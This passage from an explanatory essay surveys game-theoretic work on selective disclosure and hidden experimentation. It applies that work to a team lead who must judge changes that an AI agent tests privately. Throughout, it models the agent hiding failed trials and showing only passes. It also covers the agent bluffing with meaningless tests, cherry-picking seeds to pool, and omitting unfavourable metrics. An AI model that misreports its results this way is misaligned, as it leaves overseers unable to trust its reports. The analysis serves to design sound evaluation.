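Whether the spread falls to zero depends on how the noise behaves at very high values. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study an evaluator who sees only the highest results from a larger hidden sample, where each result is the truth plus noise. As the hidden sample grows without limit, she learns the exact truth if and only if the noise has an unbounded hazard rate. The hazard rate at a given level is the density of the noise at that level divided by the chance of exceeding it. When it is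 high, few noise values that reach that level go much higher.

With normal noise, the hazard rate keeps rising, so the best result gets closer to a predictable value as the number of trials grows. Noise with a firm upper limit has the same effect. With exponential noise, the hazard rate is constant, so each new best result beats the last by the same amount on average, and the spread of the best result doesn't shrink toward zero. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, as the number of trials grows, a single best result then becomes as informative as one trial with noise from the Gumbel distribution, a standard model of extreme values. The scale of that noise is one divided by the limiting hazard rate.

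If the noise in a single honestly reported trial has a standard deviation of 1, the best result from an unlimited number of hidden trials has a standard deviation of 0 with normal noise, 0.71 with logistic noise, 0.91 with Laplace noise and 1.28 with exponential noise. Logistic and Laplace noise look roughly bell-shaped, and a team lead with a few dozen runs could easily mistake either for normal. The inflation from selection does no harm in any of these cases, because the evaluator knows its size and subtracts it.

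Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, prove that if a sender can show a fixed number of results, each with finitely many possible values, the information in the report goes to zero as the sender has more results to choose from. With a large enough sample, the sender almost always has enough top-valued results to fill the report, whether the claim is true or false. A team lead reviewing a change picked from many experiments should therefore ask for the measured gain, not just whether the change passed.

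The limit theorem covers only noise with a log-concave density, which rules out the heavier-than-exponential tails that coding errors can produce. Suppose an error in one run in 1,000 returns an enormous gain, and the agent keeps its usual stopping thresholds. At c = 0.001, about 23% of its reports would come from the error, because a genuine run clears the threshold only about three times in 1,000. At c = 0.0001, where the agent searches longer, the figure would be 72%. Subtracting the usual inflation would not fix these reports, so the team lead would have to throw out implausibly large gains or rerun the code before applying any correction.

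### When receivers discount too little

People discount selected evidence, though usually by less than they should. Farina and colleagues tested this with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The sender saw its colour and the letters on several balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The number of balls drawn varied between sessions, up to 50, and the receiver always knew it. The receiver stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher that probability was.

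The letter A was on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow one. If the sender has drawn only one ball and it is an A, the probability of red is 0.82, and receivers guessed 0.82 on average. A sender who has drawn 50 balls will almost always have at least one A, even from a yellow urn. If that sender always shows the best ball, an A is almost no evidence of a red urn, so the probability of red is 0.50, but receivers guessed 0.64.

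Some of that gap was justified. A minority of senders held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to mislead, so an A was better evidence than it would have been from a purely selfish sender. Farina and colleagues therefore compared the guesses with the best possible response to what the senders actually did. For messages of similar quality, receivers lowered their guesses by 64% to 80% as much as the larger hidden samples warranted. With 50 balls drawn, they overestimated the probability of red by 10 to 12 percentage points on average, compared with 5 to 7 points when the sender had no spare balls to choose from.

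Suppose the team lead made the same 64% to 80% of the correct reduction after seeing three passes from 20 trials. The naive posterior is 0.999 and the correct one is 0.77, so she would end up between 0.81 and 0.85 and adopt the change. The damage would be modest, because she would adopt about 6 useless changes along with the 20 useful ones, only slightly above the ceiling.

Misjudging the number of trials can do far more harm. If the team lead thinks the agent ran ten trials when it ran 100, three passes give her a posterior of 0.96. She then adopts about 71 of the 80 useless changes, or 88%, which is fourteen times the ceiling. Farina and colleagues told their receivers how large the hidden sample was, to separate faulty reasoning from faulty information. A team lead often doesn't know this, so the laboratory figures may well understate her errors.

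Other experiments also suggest that the errors lie mainly with receivers. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a researcher could manipulate the selection of a sample before an evaluator decided whether to approve the finding. Researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but evaluators deviated from it significantly. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose one or two attributes of an item. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing attribute when the other had been disclosed, but receivers were not. An AI agent that reports accuracy but omits running time could benefit from the same lapse.

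Receivers can be too trusting even when the sender reports nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) gave senders a secret number to report truthfully or withhold, and paid them more when the receiver guessed higher. In theory, receivers should assume that a withheld number is the lowest possible, which would push senders to report every other number. In sessions with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers who got no report guessed 3.42 on average, while the withheld numbers averaged 2.62.

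In the main sessions, which used numbers from 1 to 5, Jin and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the mistake. Raising the stakes tenfold did not reduce receivers' losses. Letting people play both roles did not help by itself, and neither did showing them, after 45 rounds, how often senders had reported each number. Combining role switching with telling everyone the true number after every round almost eliminated the overestimates by the last 15 of the 45 rounds. A team lead gets comparable feedback only if someone retests the changes she adopts on fresh data, soon enough for her to connect the outcome with the report that persuaded her.

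## When the quality of each trial is fixed: cheaper trials raise the standard of evidence

To correct for the agent's search, the team lead had to know how hard it would search. But that depends on how many favourable results she demands, because an agent with a bad proposal gives up sooner when she demands more. Felgenhauer and Schulte solve for both the search and the standard of evidence at once, and conclude that cheaper trials require a higher standard.

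### Why the sender has to fail sometimes

In their model, the claim starts out equally likely to be true or false. Each trial gives the right answer with probability p, its precision, which lies between 1/2 and 1. A true claim therefore produces a favourable result with probability p, and a false one with probability 1 − p. The receiver accepts the claim if her posterior probability that it is true reaches a threshold above 1/2. She can't infer anything from how long the sender takes.

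There is always a useless equilibrium in which the receiver rejects every report because she believes that every favourable result comes with a hidden unfavourable one. The sender then has no reason to pay for trials, so nothing contradicts the receiver's belief. Felgenhauer and Schulte concentrate on equilibria in which she sometimes accepts. They prove that any such equilibrium can be replaced, leaving neither side worse off, by one in which she accepts if the report contains at least n favourable results and no unfavourable ones.

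Under this rule, whether the sender continues depends on how many favourable results it still needs and on the balance of results so far. An unfavourable result makes the sender less confident without reducing the number of favourable results it still needs, so it may quit after a run of failures.

Suppose p is 7/8, each trial costs a quarter of the stakes and one favourable result is enough. If the first trial fails, the chance that the claim is true drops to 1/8, and the chance that the next trial succeeds drops to 0.22. The sender needs a chance of at least 0.25 to justify the cost, so it quits. A favourable report must come from a single trial, so the posterior is 0.875.

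If the cost of a trial falls to a fifth of the stakes, the sender will try again after one failure, because the second trial's 0.22 chance of success is now worth paying for. A favourable report then raises the posterior to only 0.81, so a receiver who requires 0.85 has to ask for two favourable results. Faced with that standard, the sender quits if the first trial fails, and otherwise runs up to three more to get a second success. Two favourable results raise the posterior above 0.95. The receiver accepts 87% of true claims and 4% of false ones, compared with 87.5% and 12.5% when trials cost more and she asked for one result. Cheaper trials improve her decisions, partly because she can only ask for a whole number of results, and two provide more evidence than she needs.

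The report is informative because the sender sometimes fails to reach the standard. Even a sender certain that its claim is false would expect to pay only c/(1 − p) for each favourable result. If n is at most U(1 − p)/c, the sender never gains by quitting, whatever the early results. Every claim then reaches the standard, so the posterior equals the prior.

Several standards can be equilibria at the same cost per trial. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that every whole number between the lowest and highest equilibrium standards is also an equilibrium, and that neither end of this range falls when trials get cheaper or the stakes rise. The sender prefers the lowest standard. A higher standard makes each acceptance more reliable, but the receiver may reject more true claims.

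The same results can also be more or less convincing depending on who presents them. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's example, a large firm has more to gain than a small environmental group and would have kept searching for longer, so the firm needs more evidence to be as convincing.

### An illustration with an informed sender

A simpler version of the game shows how fast the standard grows. In this illustration, unlike in the paper, the sender knows from the start whether its claim is true. Once it begins, it never quits, because it can hide its failures and is never further from the standard than when it started. Collecting n favourable results takes n/p trials on average for a true claim and n/(1 − p) for a false one. A sender with a true claim searches, and one with a false claim stays out, if

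U(1 − p)/c < n < Up/c

With p = 0.8 and stakes of $1,000, the limits are as follows.

| Cost per trial | Lower limit on n | Upper limit on n | Mean trials for a true claim at the lower limit | Mean spending on a true claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 20 | 80 | 25 | $250 |
| $1 | 200 | 800 | 250 | $250 |
| $0.10 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,500 | $250 |

At the lower limit, a sender with a false claim breaks even, so the receiver should ask for one more result. That raises spending to $262.50 in the first row and adds 13 cents in the last.

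The cost per trial doesn't affect the total spending, because the receiver has to make a false claim cost the full stakes however cheap the trials are. A true claim costs (1 − p)/p times as much, which here is a quarter, and more discriminating trials would lower that fraction. In the running example, a useless change passes 5% of its trials and a useful one passes 80%, so the receiver must require at least 5 passing results at $10 a trial, or 500 at ten cents. The agent with a useful change spends about $62.50 in either case.

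*The Whole Truth?* (Janssen 2018, unpublished) studies an informed sender whose product can have any quality within a range. It again finds that if the cost per trial halves, the receiver can double the standard, and the same products win acceptance at the same total expense. The paper also separates two reasons why a report might persuade: a favourable result is more likely for a good product, and a sender with a good product is more willing to pay for the search. When the sender can hide failures, anyone who searches long enough can produce the report, so only the willingness to pay counts. The search still costs less on average when the claim is true.

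In the original model, the sender is uninformed and must use its first few trials to find out whether the claim is true, but this changes the numbers only slightly. With the paper's stopping rule and the figures in the table, a standard of 21 results at $10 a trial gives a posterior of only 0.67, because the sender quits only if its first three trials all fail. A standard of 22 gives 0.80. At ten cents a trial, the posterior first reaches 0.80 at 2,004 results. For a receiver who requires 0.8, a hundredfold cut in cost therefore raises the standard about 91-fold.

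The illustration is less reliable for trials that are barely better than a coin toss. With p = 0.51, the limits at $10 a trial are 49 and 51, and an uninformed sender learns almost nothing from its early results. Felgenhauer and Schulte point out that when trials are too imprecise, every standard may lead the sender either to search to the end or not to search at all, in which case no standard separates true claims from false ones.

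They expected cheaper computing to have this effect on research, so that authors would have to supply more robustness checks to support the same claim. The average article in the economics journal *Econometrica* grew from about 19 pages in 1985 to 37 in 2009, and appendices grew from 6% of the article (about one page) to 21% (about eight pages). These figures fit the prediction but don't test it, since appendices also hold proofs and data descriptions, and articles may have grown for other reasons.

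### Very cheap trials and free ones

The mechanism fails if trials cost nothing. Every claim can then meet any finite standard, and Felgenhauer and Schulte show that the receiver never accepts. At any positive cost in the illustration, however small, a high enough standard still works, and the spending on a true claim stays near $250 as the cost per trial approaches zero.

There is no such jump when the receiver can see every trial. Janssen shows that as the cost of each public trial falls toward zero, the outcome approaches the one with free trials, and the total cost of testing also goes to zero.

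In his example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equals the chance of passing a trial. Suppose the receiver requires an average quality of 0.9 and acceptance is worth $1,000 to the sender. With private trials, products above 0.8 win acceptance. That is worth $200 to the sender on average, but the sender spends about $179 of that on testing. With public trials, products above 0.9 are almost certain to win acceptance at almost no cost, which is worth at least $100 to the sender on average.

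Private trials can be better for the sender than public ones if the receiver is already close to accepting and the worst products almost never pass. The receiver then sets a low standard, so the search costs little and she accepts more products than she would with public trials. In Janssen's model, the receiver never does better with private trials.

#### When the report has limited room

In practice, the standard becomes too high for a report to meet long before the cost of a trial reaches zero. At a ten-thousandth of a cent per trial, the receiver in the illustration would have to demand 200 million favourable results, which would take more than six years to read at one per second.

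Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that if a report can hold at most N results, persuasion is impossible once the cost of a trial, c, is at or below U(1 − p)/N. A team lead who will look at no more than 100 results can't be persuaded when trials cost $2 or less. If she will look at only 20, the limit is $10. The sender loses too, because it can no longer prove a true claim.

Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest restricting the kinds of argument that count, since this makes favourable results harder to find and so raises their cost. By the same reasoning, a more accurate method can be less persuasive if its trials are cheaper. Suppose the sender can present only one result, and an established method has a precision of 0.8 and costs $400 a trial. The sender tries once and quits if the trial fails, because a second trial would have only a 0.32 chance of winning $1,000. A favourable result therefore gives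 a posterior of 0.8. A new method has a precision of 0.9 and costs $50 a trial. Even a sender certain that its claim is false would expect to spend only $500 to get a favourable result, so every sender continues until it has one, and the result persuades nobody. Felgenhauer and Schulte offer this as one reason why scientists can be slow to welcome new methods.

#### Accepting with some probability

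A receiver who can read only a limited number of results could accept only some of the reports that meet her standard. Felgenhauer and Schulte don't consider this, because their receiver either always accepts a given report or always rejects it. In the illustration, accepting with probability a reduces the sender's stakes from U to aU. If the team lead reads at most 20 results and trials cost ten cents, a false claim costs $10 to support and a true one $2.50. An acceptance probability just under 1% would keep false claims out and still attract true ones.

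The lottery helps very little, since she would accept only about 1% of true claims, and that share would fall in proportion to the cost of a trial. She would also have to commit to the lottery. If only true claims met the standard, she would want to accept all of them, and researchers would then start submitting false ones again. Without a commitment, she randomises only if enough false claims also meet the standard to make her indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and she then does no better than if she rejected everything. If trials cost nothing, no lottery helps, because a researcher with a false claim can always produce the report most likely to be accepted.

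#### When either answer is welcome

The failure at low cost also depends on the sender needing one particular answer. Felgenhauer and Schulte consider an editor who will publish a convincing case for the claim or against it. The sender runs trials until n results favor one side, then argues for that side. With p = 0.8, it argues for the truth 80% of the time if n is 1, 94% if n is 3 and 98% if n is 5. The cost per trial doesn't affect these figures, and a lower cost makes it easier for the editor to insist on a higher n. Cheap trials would be less of a risk for a team lead who rewarded convincing evidence that a change is useless as much as convincing evidence that it helps.

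### When the sender fixes its research in advance

In Henry's model, a sender that fixes its research in advance ends up disclosing all its results. But it does more research than it would if the receiver could observe its effort, and it is worse off as a result. The extra research can still benefit society, so forcing the sender to disclose its results can reduce welfare by removing the reason to do that research.

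A small example similar to Henry's model shows how a falling cost affects the extra research. An agent must submit all its test runs in one batch before it sees any results. The team lead then estimates the share of tasks on which a new method wins and gives the agent's project $1,000 times her estimate. Before any tests, the share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she can see how many runs the agent submitted, the agent submits none. Test runs would raise her estimate as often as they lowered it, so the agent would pay for them and still receive $500 on average.

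If the batch size is hidden, she can't expect the agent to run no tests, because it could then run a few and show her only the wins. She has to expect some number n and count any missing result as a loss. An agent that secretly ran one more test could replace a loss with a win if the test succeeded. The extra test is a win half the time, and each replacement raises her estimate by about 1/n, so the expected gain is about $500/n. She has to set n large enough that this gain doesn't exceed the cost of a run, c dollars. So n is about 500/c, and the agent spends about $500 in total.

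The exact calculation gives about 46 runs at $10 each, or about 5,000 at ten cents each. The agent spends $460 in the first case and almost $500 in the second, so nearly all the money it receives goes on proving that it has hidden nothing. Cheaper runs don't reduce this expense, but they cut the typical error in the team lead's estimate from about 6 percentage points to 0.6. Whether the research is wasteful then depends on how much that accuracy is worth to her.

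If runs were free, the agent would always want to add another, so no batch size would be stable. With a known maximum, the agent would do that many runs and disclose them all, leaving the team lead fully informed. Free runs have the opposite effect when their number is unlimited and the agent can stop whenever it likes.

### When hidden trials serve the receiver

Henry's result raises the possibility that a receiver does better when she can't watch the trials. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, also find that she gets better information when trials are private than when she can watch them, if the sender can choose how precise each one is. Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, shows that the receiver can do better with private trials even when they are free and their precision is fixed, if their number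 has a known limit.

In one of her cases, the sender wants its claim accepted whether or not it is true. It can run two free trials, each with a precision of 0.8. The prior is 0.5, and the receiver accepts only if the posterior is at least 0.75. If the receiver watches the trials, the sender stops after a favourable first result, which raises the posterior to 0.8. The receiver then accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the trials are hidden, the sender can run both and report one favourable result. That gives a posterior of only 0.73, so the receiver requires two favourable results and accepts 64% of true claims and 4% of false ones. At this threshold, accepting a false claim does the receiver three times as much harm as accepting a true one does good, so the receiver is better off when the trials are hidden. The sender is worse off, as in Henry's model.

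Herresthal's main result is that both sides can gain, but only if the sender also dislikes accepting a false claim and is less cautious than the receiver. Suppose 90 of every 100 proposed changes are useful. The team lead wants to adopt a change only if its probability of helping is at least 0.85, while the agent needs only 0.5. The agent can run up to three free trials, each with a precision of 0.7.

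If the team lead watches, the agent runs no trials. Two unfavourable results would lower the probability to 0.62, and she would reject a change that the agent still wanted. The agent would want to reject it only after three unfavourable results, which would lower the probability to 0.41. For the agent, the risk of an unwanted rejection outweighs the benefit of catching a bad change. With no trial results, the team lead adopts all 100 changes based on the prior.

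If the trials are hidden, the agent can run all three without that risk. It withdraws the change if they all fail, and otherwise shows her one favourable result. She knows it may be hiding two failures, but the probability that the change helps is now 0.93, so she adopts it.

The comparison reverses if the agent is more cautious. With a threshold of 0.7, it also wants to reject after two unfavourable results, so it is willing to test in front of her.

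| Agent's threshold | Trials | Useful changes adopted, out of 90 | Useless changes adopted, out of 10 | Value to the team lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Observed | 90 | 10 | 33 |
| 0.5 | Hidden | 87.6 | 6.6 | 50 |
| 0.7 | Observed | 81.9 | 5.1 | 53 |
| 0.7 | Hidden | 87.6 | 6.6 | 50 |

The last column adds 1 for each useful change adopted and subtracts 5.67 for each useless one, the ratio implied by the team lead's threshold of 0.85. Judged by its own threshold, the agent does better with hidden trials in both cases. The team lead prefers hidden trials only in the case where she and the agent disagree more. Herresthal finds the same division between large and small conflicts of interest in a 2021 version of the paper, where a single trial can reveal the truth.

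Both sides gain in this way only if the receiver is already inclined to accept. The team lead in the running example starts at 0.2 and requires 0.8, so the lead would reject an untested change and an agent gains nothing by avoiding tests. The agent must also care to some extent whether the change works. If its reward depends only on adoption, it will not withdraw a change even if its own trials go badly.

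The team lead would do better still if she could require all three trials and see every result. She would then adopt 70.6 useful changes and 2.2 useless ones, for a value of 58. Herresthal's comparison applies when the receiver can make trials visible but can't make the sender run them. Herresthal's example is safety studies on drugs already on the market, which companies often fail to carry out even when the regulator has asked for them. A public register might discourage a company from running a study that could lead the regulator to withdraw a drug the company still considers safe enough to sell.

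## When the sender can design each experiment

When the quality of each trial was fixed, the team lead could respond to cheaper trials only by asking for a larger number of favourable results, and she soon needed hundreds. An agent that designs its own test can convince her with a single pass if it chooses a test that a useless change would hardly ever pass.

Felgenhauer and Loerke study a sender that sets the error rates of each experiment, runs as many experiments as it likes in private and reveals whichever outcomes it wants. The receiver sees the design behind each outcome she is shown. They find that private experimentation persuades her less often than public experimentation but gives her better information, and that her decisions improve as the sender's stakes rise.

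### A test that isn't worth repeating

Suppose the agent's test always detects a useful change and has a false-positive rate of f. A pass then gives a posterior of

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8f)

This is at least 0.8 as long as f is no more than 0.0625. An agent that could commit to running the experiment once and reporting everything would choose f = 0.0625, because raising f up to that limit gets more proposals accepted. Out of 100 proposals, it would get 25 adopted, 20 useful and 5 useless, which is the most possible under Bayes' rule.

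Without that commitment, the agent can run the test again. After a failure it knows the change is useless, since a useful one always passes. Another run costs c and wins U with probability f, so it is worth running if fU is greater than c. A second failure changes nothing in this calculation, so an agent that reruns the test once will continue until it gets a pass. All 100 proposals then arrive with a pass, and the posterior drops to 0.2. The team lead can trust a pass only if

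f ≤ c/U

At stakes of $1,000, the condition gives these results.

| Cost per trial | Highest credible f | Changes adopted, out of 100 | Posterior after a pass | Agent's average profit | Its profit with commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $62.50 | 6.25% | 25 | 0.80 | $187.50 | $187.50 |
| $30 | 3% | 22.4 | 0.89 | $194 | $220 |
| $10 | 1% | 20.8 | 0.96 | $198 | $240 |
| $1 | 0.1% | 20.1 | 0.996 | $199.80 | $249 |

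As the cost of testing approaches zero, the acceptance rate approaches 20%, the share of changes that are useful. The agent earns slightly more at each step because it saves on testing, but it falls further behind what it could earn with commitment.

Most of the benefit goes to the team lead. Adopting a useless change harms her four times as much as adopting a useful one helps her, so the 5 useless changes she adopts under commitment cancel out the 20 useful ones. At $10 a trial, she adopts only 0.8 useless changes, and her net gain equals the benefit of 16.8 useful changes per 100 proposals.

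As when quality was fixed, getting a false claim accepted has to cost as much as is at stake. Here a useless change needs 1/f trials on average, which cost $1,000 in total when f is 1% and each trial costs $10. But proving a useful change now costs less. With the original test, an informed agent spent about $62.50 regardless of the cost per trial, because it needed more passes as that cost fell. With a test it designs itself, it spends $10, and less as trials get cheaper. The report also needs to include only one result, so a reader's limited time is no longer an obstacle.

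Several passes on noisy tests are weaker evidence than one pass on a precise test. Two passes on tests with a 10% false-positive rate look as strong as one pass on a test with a 1% rate. But the agent can collect the two passes one at a time and discard the failures, which takes about 20 trials and $200 for a useless change. Getting a useless change past the 1% test takes about 100 trials, because a single run has to produce the rarer false positive.

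The team lead needs a good estimate of c/U, and overestimating it is very expensive. If she thinks a trial costs $10 when it costs $1, she will trust a test with an f of 1%. An agent with a useless change will then spend about $100 on reruns to win $1,000, and she will adopt all 80 useless changes. Underestimating c/U does little damage while precision is free. If she demands an f of 0.1% when 1% would have been enough, useful changes still pass, and the agent's average profit drops from $198 to about $191. She should therefore demand an f well below the level her estimate calls for.

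### Stakes and costs in the published model

In a later paper, Felgenhauer describes the sender's preferred equilibrium in the model with Loerke. The claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the stakes, U, are set to 1. The sender runs one experiment that always comes out favourable if the claim is true and comes out favourable with probability c, the cost of a run, if it is false. The sender then stops, whatever the outcome. The false-positive rate is therefore c/U, as in the running example, and another run after a failure would have an expected net gain of zero. A receiver with a threshold of 0.8 accepts 62.5% of the time with commitment, 50.5% with private experiments at a cost of 0.01 each, and close to 50% when experiments cost almost nothing.

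*The face value of arguments with and without manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2021) describes other equilibria that neither side can improve on without hurting the other. These equilibria differ in the precision of the experiments. The team lead in the example could insist on any f between zero and c/U. At $10 a trial, her choice matters little, because the whole range covers less than one useless change per 100 proposals.

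Felgenhauer and Loerke state their result about better decisions in terms of the sender's stakes, but a lower cost has the same effect. The agent chooses its plan to maximise

U × (chance of acceptance) − c × (expected number of trials)

Dividing by the stakes, U, doesn't change the ranking of plans, and the cost c and the stakes then appear only as the ratio c/U. Doubling the stakes therefore leads to the same tests and decisions as halving the cost. This holds only if the costs of all experiments fall in the same proportion. If AI makes noisy runs cheaper but not precise ones, the effect differs from that of raising the stakes.

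Expensive trials are an exception to the finding that private experimentation persuades less often. If a trial costs more than $62.50, the agent would not rerun even the commitment test, so it gets the commitment payoff without committing. The trial can cost at most $250, or the first run would not be worthwhile. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) notes that Felgenhauer and Loerke identify conditions of this kind.

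At such costs the team lead can also ask for too much precision. A perfect test passes one change in five, which makes a trial worth $200 to the agent on average, so the agent will not run one that costs $220. If she tolerates a false-positive rate of 2.5%, the agent breaks even, and for every 100 changes tested she can adopt 20 useful ones and 2 useless ones instead of none. Felgenhauer and Xu make the same point about journals, where a demanding quality requirement can stop researchers from running a valuable experiment.

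### When a precise test costs more than a noisy one

All of this assumes that a test with an f of 0.1% costs no more than one with an f of 6%. Felgenhauer's model of private experimentation likewise assumes that every informative experiment costs the same. For AI agents, this is nearly true in some kinds of work. A proof checker often takes only seconds and almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the number of failed attempts before a machine-checked proof hardly matters. When a large set of test questions already exists, running a small trained model on all of them may cost only cents more than running it on a few.

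Elsewhere the agent has to repeat trials to get a more precise result. Suppose it pools several of the original trials, each with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, into one test. The pooled average must exceed a threshold that a useful change would exceed 99% of the time. At stakes of $1,000, the smallest pools that meet the condition are as follows.

| Cost of one original trial | Trials in the pool | False-positive rate of the pooled test | Cost of the pooled test |
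| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 3 | 2.4% | $30 |
| $1 | 5 | 0.06% | $5 |
| $0.01 | 7 | 0.001% | $0.07 |

Cutting the cost a thousandfold raises the pool only from three trials to seven, because averaging makes large errors rare very quickly. Precise experiments can therefore cost more than noisy ones without changing the result much, provided the agent can add precision at a constant cost per trial. In the last row, the agent would run a second test in case the first had missed a useful change, but would then give up.

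Pooling works only if the agent can't choose which trials go into the pool. If it can, it can run a hundred one-cent trials and pool the best seven, and a useless change will usually pass, at a total cost of one dollar. The team lead needs to know that the seven seeds or test sets were the only ones available to the agent. Otherwise she is counting selected passes, and she can't infer from a low nominal error rate that a useless change is unlikely to pass.

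Running more trials also cannot remove an error that all the trials share. For example, if the training data contain some of the test questions, a useless change can score well on every run. If such flaws keep f at 1% or above, no single pass is credible once a test costs less than $10, and further passes help only if they come from tests with different flaws.

Now suppose noisy runs are free and the only precise test costs $300. The noisy runs could be small training runs, and the precise test one large run. The team lead ignores passes from the small runs, since any change can produce them. But with enough independent small runs, the agent can privately learn whether a change is useful before it pays for the large one. Without the small runs, the agent would not spend $300 on a test that would earn it $1,000 at most a quarter of the time. With them, it pays only when the change is useful,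 and the team lead adopts all 20 useful changes and no useless ones.

This fails if the large run costs more than the $1,000 that acceptance is worth, because the agent will not pay for it even when it is certain that the change works. The team lead then sees only results from free, noisy runs and rejects everything. The approach also fails if gains on small models often disappear at scale, because the agent then cannot use more small runs to judge whether the large one is worth paying for.

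### Rules that restore the commitment payoff

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender that can run unlimited free trials. If the sender discloses one result, it must also disclose all earlier ones, so it can hide only later results. An agent under this rule would hand over its log from the first run up to a point of its choosing.

When the team lead can only adopt or reject a change, the rule makes the commitment test credible again. A useless change that fails the test with f at 0.0625 might pass on a second run, but the agent would also have to show the failure, which proves the change is useless. So the agent stops, even though another run is free. In the equilibrium it likes best, the agent gets 25 of 100 changes adopted. The team lead is worse off there than with nearly free trials and no such rule, because she no longer has a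 reason to expect a stricter test. She could do better in another equilibrium, where she insists on more precision.

The right to hide later results matters when there are more than two possible decisions. In Lou's example, a professor wants a pay rise from a dean, who thinks there is a 0.2 chance that his research is good. She gives a small rise, worth 1 to him, if that probability reaches 0.4, and a large one, worth 1.2, if it reaches 0.8. If he had to experiment in public, he would choose a test that good research always passes and bad research passes 3/8 of the time, and he would get the small rise half the time. In private, he would follow a pass on that test with a perfect test and show the second result only if it was good. A pass shown alone would therefore make the dean suspect a hidden bad result. The professor does best with a stricter test that bad research passes only 1/16 of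 the time, because a pass then earns the large rise and he gains nothing from further testing. Lou's draft puts the chance of the large rise at 40%, but the draft's own error rates give 25%. The professor's average payoff is then 0.3, compared with 0.5 in public.

A known limit on the number of trials can have the same effect as Lou's rule. Arieli and Stewart show that a sender who wants the same decision in every state can reach the commitment payoff by repeating one suitably strict experiment and showing only the best outcome. If the agent has exactly ten free runs, it can use a test with an f of 0.64%. A useless change then has a 6.25% chance of passing at least once in ten runs, the same as its chance of passing the commitment test.

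Public sequential testing reaches the same limit more directly. If tests are free and the team lead sees every result, the agent can continue after each failure and stop as soon as her posterior reaches 0.8, but it still cannot get more than 25% of its proposals adopted. Running several tests can help it reach that limit when its choice of designs is restricted, a case that *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023) examines. The agent gets 20% of proposals accepted if it runs the original test once in public, and somewhat more if it continues after a failure. As trials get cheaper, acceptance therefore rises towards 25% in public and falls towards 20% in private.

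### When the receiver has to pay to check the design

The team lead may not know how good a test is until she has spent an hour reading the script. Felgenhauer studies a receiver who sees an experiment's outcome without effort but must spend effort to see its design.

If experimentation is public and the sender can choose any design, the sender can't persuade the receiver when checking costs anything at all. An agent that expected the team lead to check would choose the commitment test, which is only just good enough to persuade her. Acting on that test gains her nothing on average, so she wouldn't pay even a cent to check. But if she doesn't check, the agent can run a meaningless test that every change passes. She therefore rejects every change. Only the agent loses from this, because she would have gained nothing from the commitment test.

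Felgenhauer finds that the breakdown persists when more informative experiments cost more. Restricting the sender's choice of experiments can prevent it. If the agent must use either a perfect test or a meaningless one, the team lead gains enough from telling them apart to pay for a check. She could also commit in advance to accept only evidence that raises her posterior to a chosen threshold, and the best threshold for her would be certainty.

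When the agent experiments privately, it can still persuade the team lead without such restrictions if testing and checking both use few enough resources. If she checks a result and finds an unexpectedly weak design, she can suspect that the agent is hiding a failure from a better test and reject the change. When experiments are public, she has no grounds for that suspicion, so she has to accept even a result that is barely convincing enough.

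In the sender's preferred equilibrium, the sender starts with the same precise experiment as before. If that fails, it sometimes gives up and sometimes runs a meaningless experiment and reports the favourable outcome. The receiver checks some favourable reports and accepts the rest without reading them.

The team lead has to check nearly all passes if a meaningless one is cheap to produce. Suppose a bluff costs the agent $1 and acceptance is worth $1,000. The agent will be indifferent between giving up and bluffing only if a bluff has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, so the team lead must check 99.9% of passes. If a bluff costs one cent, she can skip only one pass in 100,000.

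The agent in turn bluffs just often enough to make checking worthwhile. If a check costs her a tenth of what a useful change is worth, one pass in 40 is a bluff. With checks at that cost and precise tests at $10, her gain per 100 proposals drops from the equivalent of 16.8 useful changes to 14.7. Nearly all of the drop is the cost of checking about 21 passes. If a check costs more than about two thirds of the value of a useful change, this equilibrium disappears, because she would rather reject a pass than pay to check it.

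## When the receiver does not know how many trials were possible

So far, the team lead has needed to know what the agent's trials cost or how many it could run to correct for a hidden search. Often she knows neither. Dai and colleagues study this case. In their model, the sender runs one public experiment and then an unknown number of private ones. The sender learns how many private experiments it can run only after the public one. The private experiments are free, and each can be as precise as the sender wants.

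### Proving that nothing is hidden

Being able to run more trials does not hurt the sender, however many it can run, as long as the receiver knows the number. Suppose the team lead knows that the agent has exactly ten runs left after its public test. The agent can use all ten for blank experiments unrelated to the change, such as coin tosses, and show her every result. She counts ten results, concludes that none are hidden and judges the change by the public test alone. In the running example, the agent then gets its commitment payoff, which is 25 of 100 proposals adopted. It gets this payoff in every equilibrium, because it could always use the blank runs if she were more suspicious.

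In Henry's model, the sender also proves its honesty by running more trials, but it spends about as much on this when trials are cheap as when they are expensive. If each run costs c, ten blank runs cost only 10c. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Dai and colleagues add a known cost per private experiment and find that a sender of known capacity gets close to its commitment payoff once that cost is small enough.

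The proof fails if the team lead thinks the agent might have been able to run an eleventh experiment. If she knows only that the agent could run at most 1,000 experiments, an agent that can run 1,000 can still prove that it has hidden nothing, but an agent that can run only ten cannot.

### When a good result invites another test

A sender need not be worse off when the receiver does not know how many trials it could run. If the team lead can only adopt or reject the change, the public commitment test leaves her with a probability of either 0.8 or zero that the change helps. At 0.8 she already adopts it, so the agent gains nothing from further proof. At zero, no honest evidence can persuade her to adopt it. Both beliefs are therefore credible as Dai and colleagues define the term, meaning that the sender cannot gain by proving any state the belief still allows. An equilibrium with the commitment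 payoff thus exists whatever the lead thinks about the agent's capacity.

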